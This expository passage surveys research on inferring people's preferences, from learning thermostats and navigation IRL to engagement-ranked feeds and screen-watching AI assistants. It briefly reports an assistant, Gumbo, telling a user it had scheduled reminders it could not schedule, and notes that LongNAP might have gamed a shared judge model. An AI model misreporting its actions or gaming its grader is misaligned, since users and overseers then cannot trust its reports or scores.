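In August and September 2013, Yang and colleagues re-interviewed people from nine of the original households, 12 to 21 months after they installed the Nest. Many couldn't remember when they had last checked the schedule. One man said he just had faith in the thermostat, partly because it lit up when he put his hand near it.

In four of the nine households, people checked their Nest because the researchers had asked them to, and were surprised to learn that it wasn't working as they had believed. The software developer now set it to Away himself when he left for the weekend. He discovered that this cooled his empty home to 80°F, although his normal schedule let it reach 85°F during the day. He had never changed the Away temperature. Another owner had checked on his phone that the Nest was in Away mode, but found that the air conditioning had still come on during his weekend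 away. A third household found that one of its two thermostats had no schedule.

A system that treated the absence of overrides as approval would have inferred that people in these homes were satisfied for months. People may also leave a thermostat alone because they find it hard to use. One participant had found her previous thermostat so confusing that she wore a sweatshirt indoors, even in summer, instead of raising the temperature. In a separate diary study of ordinary thermostats, a woman who usually turned the heating up from 64°F to 70°F when she got home forgot to do so, and realised only after her husband had remarked on the cold two days in a row.

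### What the energy trials measured

Trials with energy meters cover many more homes, but energy use is an indirect test of whether a thermostat has learned what people want. The Bonneville Power Administration (a US federal electricity supplier) and a local utility installed Nest thermostats in 176 homes with heat pumps in Washington State. *Nest Learning Thermostat Pilot Program Savings Assessment* (Kelsven, Weber and Urbatsch, 2016) estimates that the thermostats saved 745 to 955 kWh a year per home, about 4% of total electricity use.

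About half of the participants answered a survey. Of these, 89% were at least somewhat satisfied with the Nest, and 92% were at least as comfortable as before. But 10% said they had been too cold at some point, 7% too warm, and 12% that they had been unable to make adjustments. Participants often complained that Auto-Away had come on while people were at home. Two participants admitted they had removed the thermostat, although the utility believed all 176 were still in place. The savings analysis excluded their homes.

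Some of the savings may have had nothing to do with learning people's preferences. For *A Look Inside the Eye on the Wall*, Kelsven and Weber metered the heat pumps in 13 of the homes and got usable data from eight. In similar outdoor temperatures, the compressors ran 26% of the time before the Nest was installed and 13% after, even though indoor temperatures fell only slightly. They ran less even in homes that became warmer. The average run lengthened from 14 minutes to about 30, and heat pumps are more efficient in longer runs. The comparison is weak, since most homes had only two to four weeks of measurements before installation, but it shows why lower energy use doesn't prove that the thermostat inferred people's preferences correctly.

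Park (2017), in *Evaluating the Nest Learning Thermostat*, combined three British studies that Nest had commissioned and estimated that the thermostat saved 6–7% of the gas used for heating, with a margin of error of 5.1 percentage points. One of the studies, a randomised trial in 276 homes, found no loss of comfort compared with conventional modern controls, although the comfort survey was small and may have been biased.

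Park also evaluated Seasonal Savings, an optional Nest feature that works much like Mozer's experiments with dimmer lights. It lowers the temperature by fractions of a degree overnight and at other times when people are unlikely to notice, and it stops if anyone intervenes. Homes that opted in saved a further 4.5% of their heating gas. The evaluation used heating schedules and boiler run times, so it shows that people tolerated the reductions but can't show whether they were as comfortable as before.

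In another trial, asking people to choose a schedule worked better than learning one from their adjustments. *How Does Eco-Coaching Help to Save Energy?*, by Yang, Pisharoty and colleagues, describes the 12-week trial, in which every household had a Nest thermostat. One group programmed it by hand, another used its automatic features, and a third received emails from ThermoCoach. ThermoCoach used motion sensors and Bluetooth tags to work out when each home was usually empty, then offered three schedules with different balances of comfort and saving. People could pick one, edit it or keep their own.

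The ThermoCoach group saved 4.7% more energy than the group that programmed by hand and 12.4% more than the group with automatic learning, so the automatic features did worse than people programming the same thermostat themselves. The ThermoCoach group included only 13 homes, eight of which adopted a new schedule, so a few unusual households could have affected the result. Still, it makes sense to divide the work between sensors, which can observe when people are out, and occupants, who alone can decide how much comfort they would give up to save money.

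Programming a thermostat by hand doesn't guarantee savings either. Brandon, Clapp and colleagues (2022), in *The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies*, studied 1,385 Californian households that had volunteered for a trial. A randomly selected group received smart thermostats, which they programmed themselves. The thermostats had no significant effect on energy use. Electricity use fell by an estimated 0.09% and gas use rose by an estimated 1.70%. People generally chose efficient schedules but overrode them about 1.7 times a day, mostly in ways that used more energy.

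A learning thermostat would have to decide whether to follow the schedule, which people chose in advance, or the override, which they chose when they felt cold. A system that learned from the schedules would infer that people wanted to save energy, while one that learned from the overrides would infer that they cared more about comfort. Some large overrides probably involved no conflict between the two goals. A few households scheduled the heating to drop to about 55°F (13°C) every morning and overrode it when they got home, which was at a different time each day.

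### When many people share a room

In the Ottawa academic building where one zone saved up to 12.7%, the system learned from how occupants reacted to small temperature changes. BrainBox AI identifies the underlying paper as *Adaptive thermostat preference learning using behaviour nudging and multi-armed bandits*, which the company's president co-wrote. A *multi-armed bandit* repeatedly tries several options and gradually favours the ones that work best. Here, a setting counts as a success if it uses less energy and nobody responds, and as a failure if someone overrides it.

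The absence of an override is even weaker evidence of comfort in a shared room than in a home. If five people in a seminar are too cold and each has a 10% chance of adjusting the thermostat before the end, the chance that none of them does is 0.9⁵, or 59%. The system would therefore record the temperature as acceptable more often than not. Someone who does adjust the thermostat may be the only person in the room who wanted a change.

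Explicit complaints are less ambiguous. *Development of a Bayesian based adaptive optimisation algorithm for the thermostat settings* used about 19 months of occupants' discomfort reports to find suitable settings for a large open-plan office. Such reports can show who is too warm and who is too cold, but the office still has to choose one temperature, which won't suit everyone.

### What thousands of thermostats record

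Kane and Sharma used data that the owners of 27,764 ecobee thermostats had agreed to share, and concentrated on about 1,400 people who lived alone. On average, these people changed the temperature by hand 0.9 times a day. More than half of the changes replaced a setting the same person had chosen earlier, rather than one chosen by the thermostat. So even people living alone often wanted a different temperature from the one they had last chosen.

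Kane and Sharma suspect that the valve theory explains some of this, since people who set the dial too high to heat a room faster will have to turn it down again. About 20% of users tended to make several more changes after the first. Another 52% tended to make one more, which Kane and Sharma attribute to people misjudging what temperature they would find comfortable. But the same record could come from someone who felt cold after a shower and warm again after cooking. Kane and Sharma also assume that people at home change the setting to become more comfortable, because about 60% of changes used more energy. The other 40% or so used less, and some of those may have been attempts to save money.

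Large datasets may still contain little evidence about any one person. In ASHRAE Journal's *How Users Overriding Smart Thermostats Affects Energy Performance* (2021), Brent Huchuk explains that his team had hoped to predict overrides by finding people who made them repeatedly under similar conditions, but most thermostats had few overrides and the conditions varied widely. It seems easier to predict which households will override than when. *Factors Affecting Override Behavior during Demand Flexibility from High-Resolution Smart Thermostat Data* (2022) found that a history of overrides was an important predictor of how occupants would respond when a utility adjusted their thermostats.

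ecobee's *Scaling the science of comfort* reports that more than 200,000 people now share their thermostat data. These records will help researchers describe common habits, but other people's data can't show whether a particular household had a visitor.

Some people record what a setting is for. In *Who Programs Their Thermostat and How?*, Méndez, Meier and colleagues examined nine years of ecobee data from 1,263 Californian households and found 514 schedule names that users had made up, including "yoga", "movie time" and "puppy". These names helped predict how long the heating and cooling ran, even after the researchers allowed for the weather and the type of user. A system could use them as clues to what people intend, much as it could use flagged exceptions.

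Most households provide no such clues, however. In the largest group, 63% of the sample, people used only the factory schedule names and set similar temperatures for being at home, asleep and away. Their settings showed no detectable change during the 2020 pandemic, when many people spent far more time at home. A setting that hasn't changed for years may therefore reflect a choice someone made at installation and never revisited.

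### One-off changes in current products

Several current thermostats treat a manual change as temporary, so they don't need to infer what it means. According to Mysa's *Schedule Holds*, a temperature set on the device lasts until the next scheduled change, and users can choose a different end time in the app. Lennox distinguishes between temporary and permanent holds. The ecobee thermostats in Kane and Sharma's data could hold a manual setting for two hours, for four hours, until the next scheduled event, or indefinitely.

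These designs reverse exception flagging, because every change is an exception unless the user makes it permanent. The family with the visiting daughter could turn the temperature down for an evening without altering the schedule. This default also suits many of the changes in Kane and Sharma's data, since those made in the early evening typically lasted an hour and a half to three hours. But the thermostat doesn't learn from the changes, so someone who never edits the schedule may have to make the same correction every day.

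### People who can't correct the thermostat

The errors documented in these homes mostly caused discomfort and wasted energy, and people could often correct them. The developer whose home reached 80°F noticed the heat and turned the temperature down. An infant or someone confined to bed couldn't do that. They may also be more likely to experience the error, because they rarely walk past a wall sensor, and a thermostat that relies on motion and overrides could receive the same data from them as from an empty house.

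The Bonneville survey can't show how often this happens, because its reports of cold and overheated homes came from people who were able to fill in a form. Auto-Away limits the possible harm, since it only adjusts the temperature to a level the user can set. But people choose that level for an empty house, and some, like the developer, never check it.

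## Evidence from millions of trips and clicks

A thermostat may get only one or two adjustments a day to learn from, but navigation apps and social media feeds record millions of choices. The routes people choose reflect what they want fairly closely, but their clicks often don't, and researchers disagree about what a system should learn from instead of clicks.

### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues tested maximum entropy IRL on the routes of 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, who covered more than 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. In 2008, this was the largest IRL problem they knew of. They divided the GPS records into about 13,000 trips and discarded roughly 30% as too short, too noisy or too full of loops. The model described each route by 22 features, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns. It used a fifth of the remaining trips to learn how much weight the drivers gave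 each feature, then predicted the routes of the other trips from their start and end points.

Predicting that drivers would take the fastest route was correct for 72.4% of the distance, and the IRL model added about six percentage points. The share of trips predicted at least 90% correctly rose from 43.1% to 53.0%. Most of the success therefore came from assuming that taxi drivers want to arrive soon, which requires no learning.

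Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) tested predictions in *Navigate Like a Cabbie* because the quality of a recommendation is hard to assess. They cite an earlier study in which only 35% of 2,517 routes were the fastest according to a commercial route planner. They also asked 21 students to choose between seven routes connecting two familiar places. No route was the favourite of more than eight students in any situation, and 15 students changed their choice depending on conditions such as rush hour or snow. The taxi model used one set of weights for all 25 drivers, so it may be a compromise that fits none of them exactly.

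### 110 million trips on Google Maps

In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes and colleagues (2024) applied IRL to the world's road network, with about 200 million states. They used 110 million trips for training and 10 million for testing, all from the same two weeks. To make this feasible, they trained a separate model for each region and assumed that drivers choose noisily for only a limited number of road segments and take the best route after that. Rawat and Rust call it the largest published real-world application of IRL.

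Barnes and colleagues report a 16–24% improvement in "route quality". By this they mean how often the suggested route matched the recorded trip exactly:

| Method | Cars, worldwide | Cars, nine test cities | Mopeds and scooters, nine test cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 38.9% | 40.3% | 45.1% |
| Fastest route with hand-set penalties | 42.8% | 42.7% | 44.8% |
| IRL with general road features | not tested | 46.3% | 50.0% |
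| IRL that also adjusts individual road segments | 49.6% | 50.3% | 55.6% |

The 16% is a relative gain, from 42.8% to 49.6%, or about seven percentage points. The 24% is for mopeds and scooters and comes only from the nine cities, because worldwide data weren't available. Even the best model failed to match about half of the car trips exactly, but this is a strict standard, since the average drive crossed about 100 road segments and a single different segment counts as a failure. A more lenient measure, the share of segments in either route that appear in both, rose from 69.1% to 72.1% worldwide.

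The full model has 360 million parameters, nearly all of them adjustments to individual road segments. In the nine cities, these adjustments account for slightly more than half of the improvement over the hand-set penalties. They are the hardest part of the model to interpret as preferences, because some correct errors in the map. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because it had a gate, although the gate is never closed. The model learned a large positive reward for that segment, which cancelled the penalty for private roads and need not reflect any preference for the road itself. If someone corrected the map without retraining the model, the segment's reward would be too high.

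### A match with the trip taken

Suppose a driver always takes a 25-minute road home because they don't know about a quiet 20-minute route they would prefer. This test gives full marks to an app that suggests the usual road and none to an app that suggests the quiet route. It measures how well a system predicts what drivers do, including what they do out of habit or because they don't know the alternatives. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that their model will learn some rewards that don't reflect what people want, because the recorded trips are imperfect.

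The drivers were also using the app's navigation on these trips. Some presumably took a road because the app recommended it, just as Mozer came home at six partly because his house predicted he would. Part of the improvement could therefore come from learning the app's routing rather than the drivers' tastes. A stronger test would suggest different routes to randomly chosen drivers, then compare how often they left the route, how long they took and which route they said they preferred.

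Even so, route choice is unusually well suited to this kind of inference. The driver types in the destination, so the system has to infer only the trade-offs, such as how much extra time the driver would accept to avoid unpaved roads. Drivers experience the result within the hour and can choose differently next time. If the system gets a trade-off slightly wrong, the driver usually loses a few minutes.

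### Reading clicks as wants

People open a social media feed without saying what they want, so the platform has to guess, mostly by predicting what they will react to. In April 2023, Twitter's ranking used predictions of ten kinds of engagement, including whether someone would reply to a tweet, share it, or spend at least two minutes on it. TikTok's system reportedly predicted how long people would watch a video and whether they would like it or comment.

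Ranking posts this way treats engagement as a sign that the person wants to see the post. Economists make the same assumption, called revealed preference, about purchases, but engagement is weaker evidence. Shoppers give up money for what they buy, while someone may linger on a post because it appals them or because their phone rang. Platforms also have a financial reason not to examine this difference too closely. *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (ProMarket, 2025) points out that most of their revenue comes from advertising, so they earn more when people stay longer.

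In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared the tweets that Twitter's ranking selected with the tweets users said they wanted. They recruited 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter would have shown each person, while hiding them from view. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. They then showed the person both sets in random order and asked about each tweet, including whether the person wanted to see tweets like it.

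The table shows how the engagement-based selection differed from the chronological one. The unit is the standard deviation, which measures how much the answers varied across the chronological tweets.

| What participants reported | Difference |
|---|---|
| Wanting to see tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |
| Anger expressed in the tweet, all tweets | +0.47 |
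| Anger expressed in the tweet, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Feeling better about political opponents after reading | −0.17 |
| Feeling happy after reading, all tweets | +0.12 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement-based feed, so by that measure it was the better one. But when people were asked, their answers showed it was only very slightly better overall and was worse for politics. This shows that time spent is a poor guide to which political tweets people want. It doesn't show that people disliked the feed as a whole, and the feed even made them a little happier as well as angrier.

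Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the same tweets, about 20 per person, by picking the ten that each person most wanted to see. It contained less anger and hostility, but nearly all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. The third feed also had fewer tweets from political opponents. Asking people what they wanted removed some of the effects of impulsive clicking, but it kept a bias that people seem to hold even on reflection.

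These answers also have weaknesses. Participants had to judge every tweet, including those they would normally scroll past, and may have tired of the questions. They were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. The third feed was also limited because it drew on a small pool of tweets, about half of which came from the engagement ranking. Readers might have welcomed civil posts from the other side if there had been more of them.

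### Two selves and one feed

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, explain how a platform could go wrong even if it only wanted to make its users happy. They compare the platform to a party host whose guest has eaten nearly all the crisps. The guest may love crisps, or may hope the host will move the bowl out of reach. Refilling whatever gets eaten will serve the guest well if the food is salad, but may serve them badly if it is crisps.

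The model divides a person into an impulsive self and a reflective self, and counts only the reflective self's benefit. Each post is worth v on average to the reflective self, and reading it means giving up something else worth W. After each post, the reflective self is still interested with probability q. Once it loses interest, further posts are worth nothing. But each post also has a probability p of gripping the impulsive self, which then moves on to the next post before the reflective self can decide to leave.

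A visit therefore has two phases. During the first, which lasts 1/(1 − q) posts on average, the person gains v − W per post. During the second, the person has had enough but keeps scrolling for another p/(1 − p) posts, and each of these costs W. Altogether:

posts per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net benefit would be negative, the reflective self foresees this and doesn't open the app at all. Suppose that v = 1.5 and W = 1:

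| Feed | q | p | Posts per visit | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original feed | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Holds the reader's interest for longer | 0.929 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| More gripping | 0.9 | 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| More gripping still | 0.9 | 0.833 | 15 | 0 |
| Slightly too gripping | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

The second and third feeds both lengthen visits from 10 posts to 14. One makes the person better off and the other takes away most of the benefit, but a platform that measures only visit length would count them as equally successful. If it keeps making the feed more gripping, visits get longer until the user suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform can change only p, the feed that produces the longest visits leaves the user with no net benefit.

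Gripping posts aren't always bad in this model. Suppose that raising p also makes posts more valuable, so that v = 1.5 + 0.4p. As p rises from 0 to 0.5, the net benefit rises from 5 to 6. It then falls, reaching zero when p is about 0.9. Engagement is therefore a good guide to net benefit only until the benefit peaks, and the length of visits doesn't show where that peak is.

The model is theoretical and uses invented numbers, so it can't show how many people are in this position. Kleinberg and colleagues do cite experiments in which people who gave up social media seemed no less happy, and some seemed happier. They also assume that the reflective self's preferences are the real ones. This assumption is harder to test, and the judgement of every feed in the table depends on it.

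### The case for trusting choices

In *Behavioral Welfare Economics* (Bernheim, 2008), the economist B. Douglas Bernheim objects to this kind of assumption because the same choices can fit several accounts of a divided mind. Someone who keeps putting off unpleasant tasks may be a patient person who gives in to temptation, or an impatient person who worries too much about the distant future when making plans. Both explanations predict the same behaviour but differ on when the person is making a mistake. Bernheim doubts that brain scans could settle this, because they may show which regions are active but not which activity counts as the person's real preference.

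He is equally doubtful about asking people how they feel. If someone with a gun demands that you say you are extremely happy, your reported happiness will go up. Milder pressures have the same effect. If a policy cuts everyone's income by 5% while making it bad manners to complain, surveys might show no loss. People also have to combine many feelings into one answer, and may do so differently at 25 and at 50. In the Twitter study, some participants may have said they didn't want angry tweets because that seemed the respectable answer and they lost nothing by giving it.

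For these reasons, Bernheim would keep choices as the standard. He suggests that they may be good indicators of well-being, that deferring to them may lead to better government, or that they may deserve respect in themselves. This is a strong argument against replacing clicks with a satisfaction survey and treating it as the truth. It is a weaker defence of ranking by clicks, because people also choose to mute accounts, set time limits and delete apps.

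### Which choices count

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose a rule for choices that conflict. One option is better than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. If someone always picks a documentary over a quarrel, the documentary is better for them. If they plan to watch the documentary tomorrow but then pick the quarrel, the rule ranks neither above the other. Some people would trust the plan, because temptation can't distort it. Others would trust the later choice, because they think people only appreciate a pleasure properly when it is in front of them. Bernheim and Rangel argue that the choices alone can't show which to trust.

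With thousands of clicks per person, nearly every pair of options will have some conflicting choices, so the strict rule would reveal very little about what people want from a feed. Bernheim and Rangel make the rule more informative by excluding choices in which people misunderstood their options. Their example is American visitors to Britain who look left before stepping into the road, although they know that traffic comes from the right. Stepping out in front of a car doesn't show that these visitors want to be hit. Evidence from psychology or neuroscience can help identify such mistakes, but conclusions about what a person wants must still rest on their other choices.

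Lingering on a tweet might be a mistake of this kind. The reader thinks they are only choosing to finish one tweet, but the ranking system responds by showing them more like it. A reader who doesn't know this has misunderstood what they were choosing. This would be a reason to give more weight to deliberate controls, such as a button for seeing fewer posts of a certain kind, even if the reflective self is not always right.

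Two simpler solutions don't work as well. Going by what a person does most often can mislead a platform, because someone may linger on 300 quarrels in an app and delete it once, and the deletion may be the better considered choice. Asking people in advance which of their choices should count is also flawed, because their answer is itself a choice made at a distance, so it can't show impartially that such choices deserve priority.

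### Standards for a feed

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that preferences are the wrong target for most AI systems, however carefully they are inferred. They say people often construct a preference on the spot from values that may have no common scale, such as being informed and being kind. A reward function has to put these values on one scale even if the person never has. Tan and colleagues think this is acceptable for narrow tasks in which people are willing to make the trade-off. Choosing a route seems to be such a task, since most drivers can say roughly how many extra minutes they would accept to avoid a bad road. It is much less clear how many minutes of amusement would make up for thinking worse of one's neighbours.

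Instead, they propose that an AI system should follow standards suited to its role, and that everyone with a stake in the system should help negotiate them. For a feed, one standard might be not to favour hostile posts just because they hold attention. One worry is that this lets other people decide what someone may see. Tan and colleagues offer a research agenda and say they don't aim to prove any one thesis decisively, so how these negotiations would work remains largely open.

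A standard needn't override users completely, though. Milli and colleagues tried a version of their third feed that followed people's answers but broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility towards political opponents. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side. Northwestern University (2026) reports an experiment that went further. Its feed gave less prominence to people who post very often and to posts likely to be toxic. The researchers analysed about 20 million posts over two months and surveyed participants every week. The feed reduced exposure to toxic content, and people enjoyed the platform as much as before. However, the researchers set the standard themselves, whereas Tan and colleagues would want the feed's users to have a say in it.

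## Tests of AI assistants that watch a user's screen

A social media platform records only what people do in its own app. An assistant that takes screenshots of a whole computer can also see messages from friends, half-written reports and bank balances, which give it far more evidence of what the user wants. Recent versions use multimodal language models, which process images as well as text. They read the screen and describe the person's goals in ordinary sentences. They have no reward function and don't calculate how a person with a given goal would behave.

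### Guesses in words

In *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (2025), Shaikh, Sapkota and colleagues built a system of this kind, which they call a general user model (GUM). One language model, Qwen 2.5 VL, turns screenshots into a written record of what the user did. Another, Llama 3.3, uses the record to propose, retrieve and revise guesses about the user.

To propose a guess, the model writes down what the record suggests, states a conclusion and rates its confidence from 1 to 10. In the paper's example, someone switches between a draft and a cooking video, and the model writes "User periodically views ice cream recipes while writing", with a confidence of 6. The model also estimates how soon the guess will be out of date. The system then retrieves older guesses that share words with the new one, favouring recent ones, and the model labels each one identical, similar or unrelated.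 Finally, the model revises the related guesses using their evidence. In the example, the user later sends ice cream recipes to a colleague during a meeting, which produces another guess with a confidence of 6. The model's revised guess is "User is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes", with a confidence of 10.

Shaikh and colleagues loosely compare this to Bayesian updating, but no formula produces the 10. If the two observations were independent and each alone raised even odds to 60%, Bayes' rule would give 69% for the two together. The revised guess also makes a stronger claim than either original guess, since someone who looks at recipes while writing may be taking a planned break.

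Numbers for what the user wants appear only when the system decides whether to interrupt. An assistant called Gumbo uses the guesses to think of helpful suggestions. For each one, the language model estimates the probability P that the user would value it, the benefit B if they do, the cost F of an unwanted interruption and the cost M of missing a useful one. Gumbo shows the suggestion if

P × B − (1 − P) × F > −P × M

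With B = 6, F = 4 and M = 2, Gumbo interrupts whenever P is above one third. The language model supplies all four numbers from its written guesses, without fitting them to the user's choices, so the rule only resembles a small reward function. Too many suggestions still got through, so the researchers limited Gumbo to one a minute.

### How often the guesses were right

In the first test, 18 people let the system process their last 200 emails and then judged a sample of its guesses. They marked 76% as correct. Simpler versions did about as well, with 73% when the system couldn't retrieve older guesses and 74% when it couldn't revise them either. Bland guesses are easy to get right. One participant, for example, marked as correct a guess that they were aware of the risks of investing. But when participants compared guesses side by side, they preferred those of the full system.

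The researchers also measured *calibration*, or how closely the stated confidence matches the share of guesses that are right. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence (from 0 to 1) and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. The full system scored 0.17, against 0.36 without retrieval, and every guess with a confidence of 10 was correct. But a system that gave every guess a confidence of 76% would have scored 0.18, so varying the confidence between guesses improved the overall score only slightly.

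Five people then used Gumbo for five days, with no suggestions on the first day. They judged 79% of the sampled guesses correct, but the Brier score was 0.28, worse than the 0.25 a system would get by giving every guess a confidence of 50%. Shaikh and colleagues still describe the guesses as calibrated, because the errors came from too little confidence. Underconfidence is safer than overconfidence in an assistant that acts on its guesses, but its confidence scores are a poor basis for deciding when to act.

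Participants rated a quarter of Gumbo's suggestions 6 or 7 out of 7. One person received a schedule for moving house that took account of their budget, their roommate and the moving date. Another 21% of suggestions had the right idea but were poorly carried out. Gumbo told one user that it had scheduled reminders, although it could not do so. Two of the five participants wanted to keep the system, but all five knew the researchers directly or through an acquaintance.

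Guesses that stated plain facts made little impression on participants ("It's just me"). One participant felt "validated" by a guess that unread emails were stressing them, but another found such guesses judgmental.

Some errors arose because much of what appears on a screen doesn't come from the user. In the email test, the system treated a phishing message as evidence of the recipient's interests, with fairly high confidence. Participants also flagged 7 of the full system's 180 guesses as violating their privacy, despite a filter designed to prevent such violations.

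A later assistant, Coco, described in *Deep Personalization* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, 2026), builds on GUM's guesses and learns when its user wants help. It counts an offer of help as right if the user accepts it and wrong if they dismiss it. Training on these responses alone could teach a system to stay quiet, so Coco also looks back for times when the user got stuck, repeated an operation or turned to an AI for help, and counts its earlier silence as a mistake. Over a week with ten people, its F1 score rose from 0.20 to 0.52. F1 combines the share of a system's positive predictions that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and 1 is perfect. The researchers acknowledge that looking back finds moments when help might have been welcome but doesn't confirm that the user wanted it.

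### Predicting the next two minutes

Asking people to judge a system's guesses takes time, and they may judge generously. Researchers can avoid both problems by testing predictions of behaviour against what the person then does. In *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction*, Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues (2026) used screenshots from 1,837 hours of phone use by 20 people over four weeks in 2021. A multimodal model converted the screenshots into about 360,000 short descriptions of actions, each covering around 15 seconds.

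The LongNAP system reads a user's last 16 actions and predicts the next eight. It first writes a note about what the user may be doing and uses it to search its earlier notes about the same person. It then revises the note and makes its prediction. Another model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, compares the prediction with what the person did and scores it from 0 to 1. This score is the reward in reinforcement learning, so LongNAP learns to write notes that lead to better predictions.

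The researchers trained a separate LongNAP for each person on the first two weeks of data and tested it on the fourth week. LongNAP scored 0.38 on average. Gemini 3.0 Flash scored 0.27 when given examples from the person's past, and Qwen 2.5 VL 7B, the small model that LongNAP uses, scored 0.21 with ordinary training. About 17% of LongNAP's predictions scored at least 0.5, which roughly means that most of the actions matched. Among the most confident tenth of predictions, 26% scored that high.

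Because LongNAP's training and grading used the same judge, the system could have learned to score higher without predicting any better. Two of the researchers therefore compared predictions by hand, and they preferred LongNAP's in 79% of its comparisons. The answer key is less certain, because in a separate test on computer recordings, descriptions written from screenshots alone scored only about 0.60 against human ones. Some of LongNAP's apparent errors may therefore be errors in the key.

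Even a perfect score wouldn't show that the system knew what users wanted. The paper describes a user who snoozes an alarm three times. A model might predict a fourth snooze and may well be right, but people set alarms because they want to get up. One of the two most predictable people used their phone almost exclusively to fill in online surveys, and the score would be the same whether they enjoyed the surveys or needed the money. Shaikh and colleagues point out that someone who habitually procrastinates may not want an assistant that helps them procrastinate.

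LongNAP's notes mention habits and preferences. In a test on five of the users, removing the notes lowered the average score from 0.38 to 0.30. But training scores each note only by the prediction that follows it, and the researchers leave open whether the notes are accurate.

### Matching what people said they were doing

For *GUIDE*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked 54 novices to think aloud while they worked on open-ended tasks in ten programs, including Photoshop and Excel. The 120 recordings total 67.5 hours. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted labels for each clip, mainly from the narration, and people checked them. The tested models received 32 frames from each clip and no sound.

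| What the model had to identify | Best score | Best model | Score without looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user was doing (nine options) | 44.6% | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% |
| The user's immediate goal (four options) | 71.4% | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25% |
| Whether the user needed help | 69.8% | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66% |
| What help they needed (four options) | 55.0% | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25% |

The other six models were Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Qwen3-VL-8B, InternVideo2.5-8B and InternVL3-8B. The last column shows the score from random guessing, except on whether the user needed help, where it shows the 66% from always answering "yes". Seven of the eight models scored below 66% on that question. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised only 9% of the moments when people needed help. The models often mistook frustration for purposeful work, an understandable error because someone who keeps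 pressing "undo" may be lost or may be refining a design. Gemini 2.5 Pro may have led on this question partly because it helped draft the labels.

When the researchers told the models what the user was doing and trying to achieve, all eight became much better at choosing the right kind of help. InternVideo2.5-8B gained the most, rising from 23.7% to 73.9%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 82.8%. But this information came from the labels, and an assistant that only watches the screen wouldn't have it. The gain shows how much good help depends on knowing the goal, but it doesn't show how well an assistant would do if it had to work out the goal itself.

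The *GUIDE* questions are also easier than real life because the right goal is always among the options. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Act2Intention*, set a harder test with data from 90 phone users who typed a short statement of their intention when they switched apps. Models had to write a description of the intention, and the researchers scored how close its meaning was to the user's statement, with 1 as a perfect match. Seven commercial models, from GPT-3.5 to Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored between 0.17 and 0.32. Small open models trained on the dataset scored between 0.47 and 0.50.

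Some of that improvement comes from the trained models learning how the statements were phrased. On a 100-point measure of shared wording, the commercial models scored below 9 and the trained ones about 50. The intentions are also narrow. "Order a no-ice Starbucks Latte via Meituan" describes the goal of a few taps, but not whether the person prefers coffee to tea or whether the drink is for them.

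### Purpose where there is none

*PIRA-Bench* (Chai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models: GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5-Plus and Seed-1.8. Each model processed 100 sequences of about 32 screenshots and had to suggest what the user would want to do next, such as booking a restaurant after a chat about dinner. The sequences included aimless activity such as idle scrolling. Even with a memory system that kept track of unfinished tasks, the models' F1 scores were only 50% to 57%, while people scored 94%.

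Screens of aimless browsing caused most of the wrong suggestions. When the researchers removed these screens, the share of GPT-5.2's suggestions that were right rose from 51% to 92%. The model found about 84% of the true intentions either way, so the extra errors were intentions it had wrongly inferred from aimless browsing.

The correct answers for this test came from annotators, not from the users. Three annotators looked at each sequence, and the researchers kept the intentions that at least two of them named. The 94% therefore shows that people interpret a screen similarly, but not that they are right about what the user wants. The food-truck experiments had the same limitation. The annotators also received a profile of the user, and the benchmark counts it as correct to suggest luxury property to a wealthy person and cheap rentals to a student. If the wealthy person were looking for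 a room for their daughter, the stereotyped answer would still count as correct.

*GUIDE* and *PIRA-Bench* both date from March 2026, and developers have since released stronger models, so the scores don't reliably show how well the best current models would do. The weaknesses in the answer keys would still affect tests of those models.

### Recognising oneself in a guess

In *What Are You Really Trying to Do?*, Sapkota, Jörke and colleagues (2026) tried to infer goals that last for years. Their system, Tempo, uses Gemini 3 Flash to group what happens on the screen into actions, actions into recurring activities, and activities into "strivings", such as preserving family ties while living abroad. It also uses a questionnaire about the person's circumstances and priorities. Fourteen people ran it for a week, then rated the results.

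Participants rated 80% of Tempo's strivings as accurate, compared with 79% for a version without the questionnaire and 79% for one without the questionnaire or the intermediate levels. As in the email test, accuracy ratings barely differed between sophisticated and simple systems. But the questionnaire raised the share of strivings that people felt matched their priorities from 73% to 87%, although some may have recognised their own answers. It also led Tempo to make confident mistakes. One participant objected, "I am not pivoting to a career as a software engineer."

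Users can rewrite, merge or delete a striving, or move an activity from one striving to another, and Tempo has to keep these changes in later rounds. Tempo once interpreted the first author's messages about research paperwork as an effort to build a professional community. When the author removed that activity, the system assigned the messages to research and merged two strivings into one. But people need to know the right answer to make a correction. One participant could tell that a striving was wrong but said, "I don't really know what the goal is myself."

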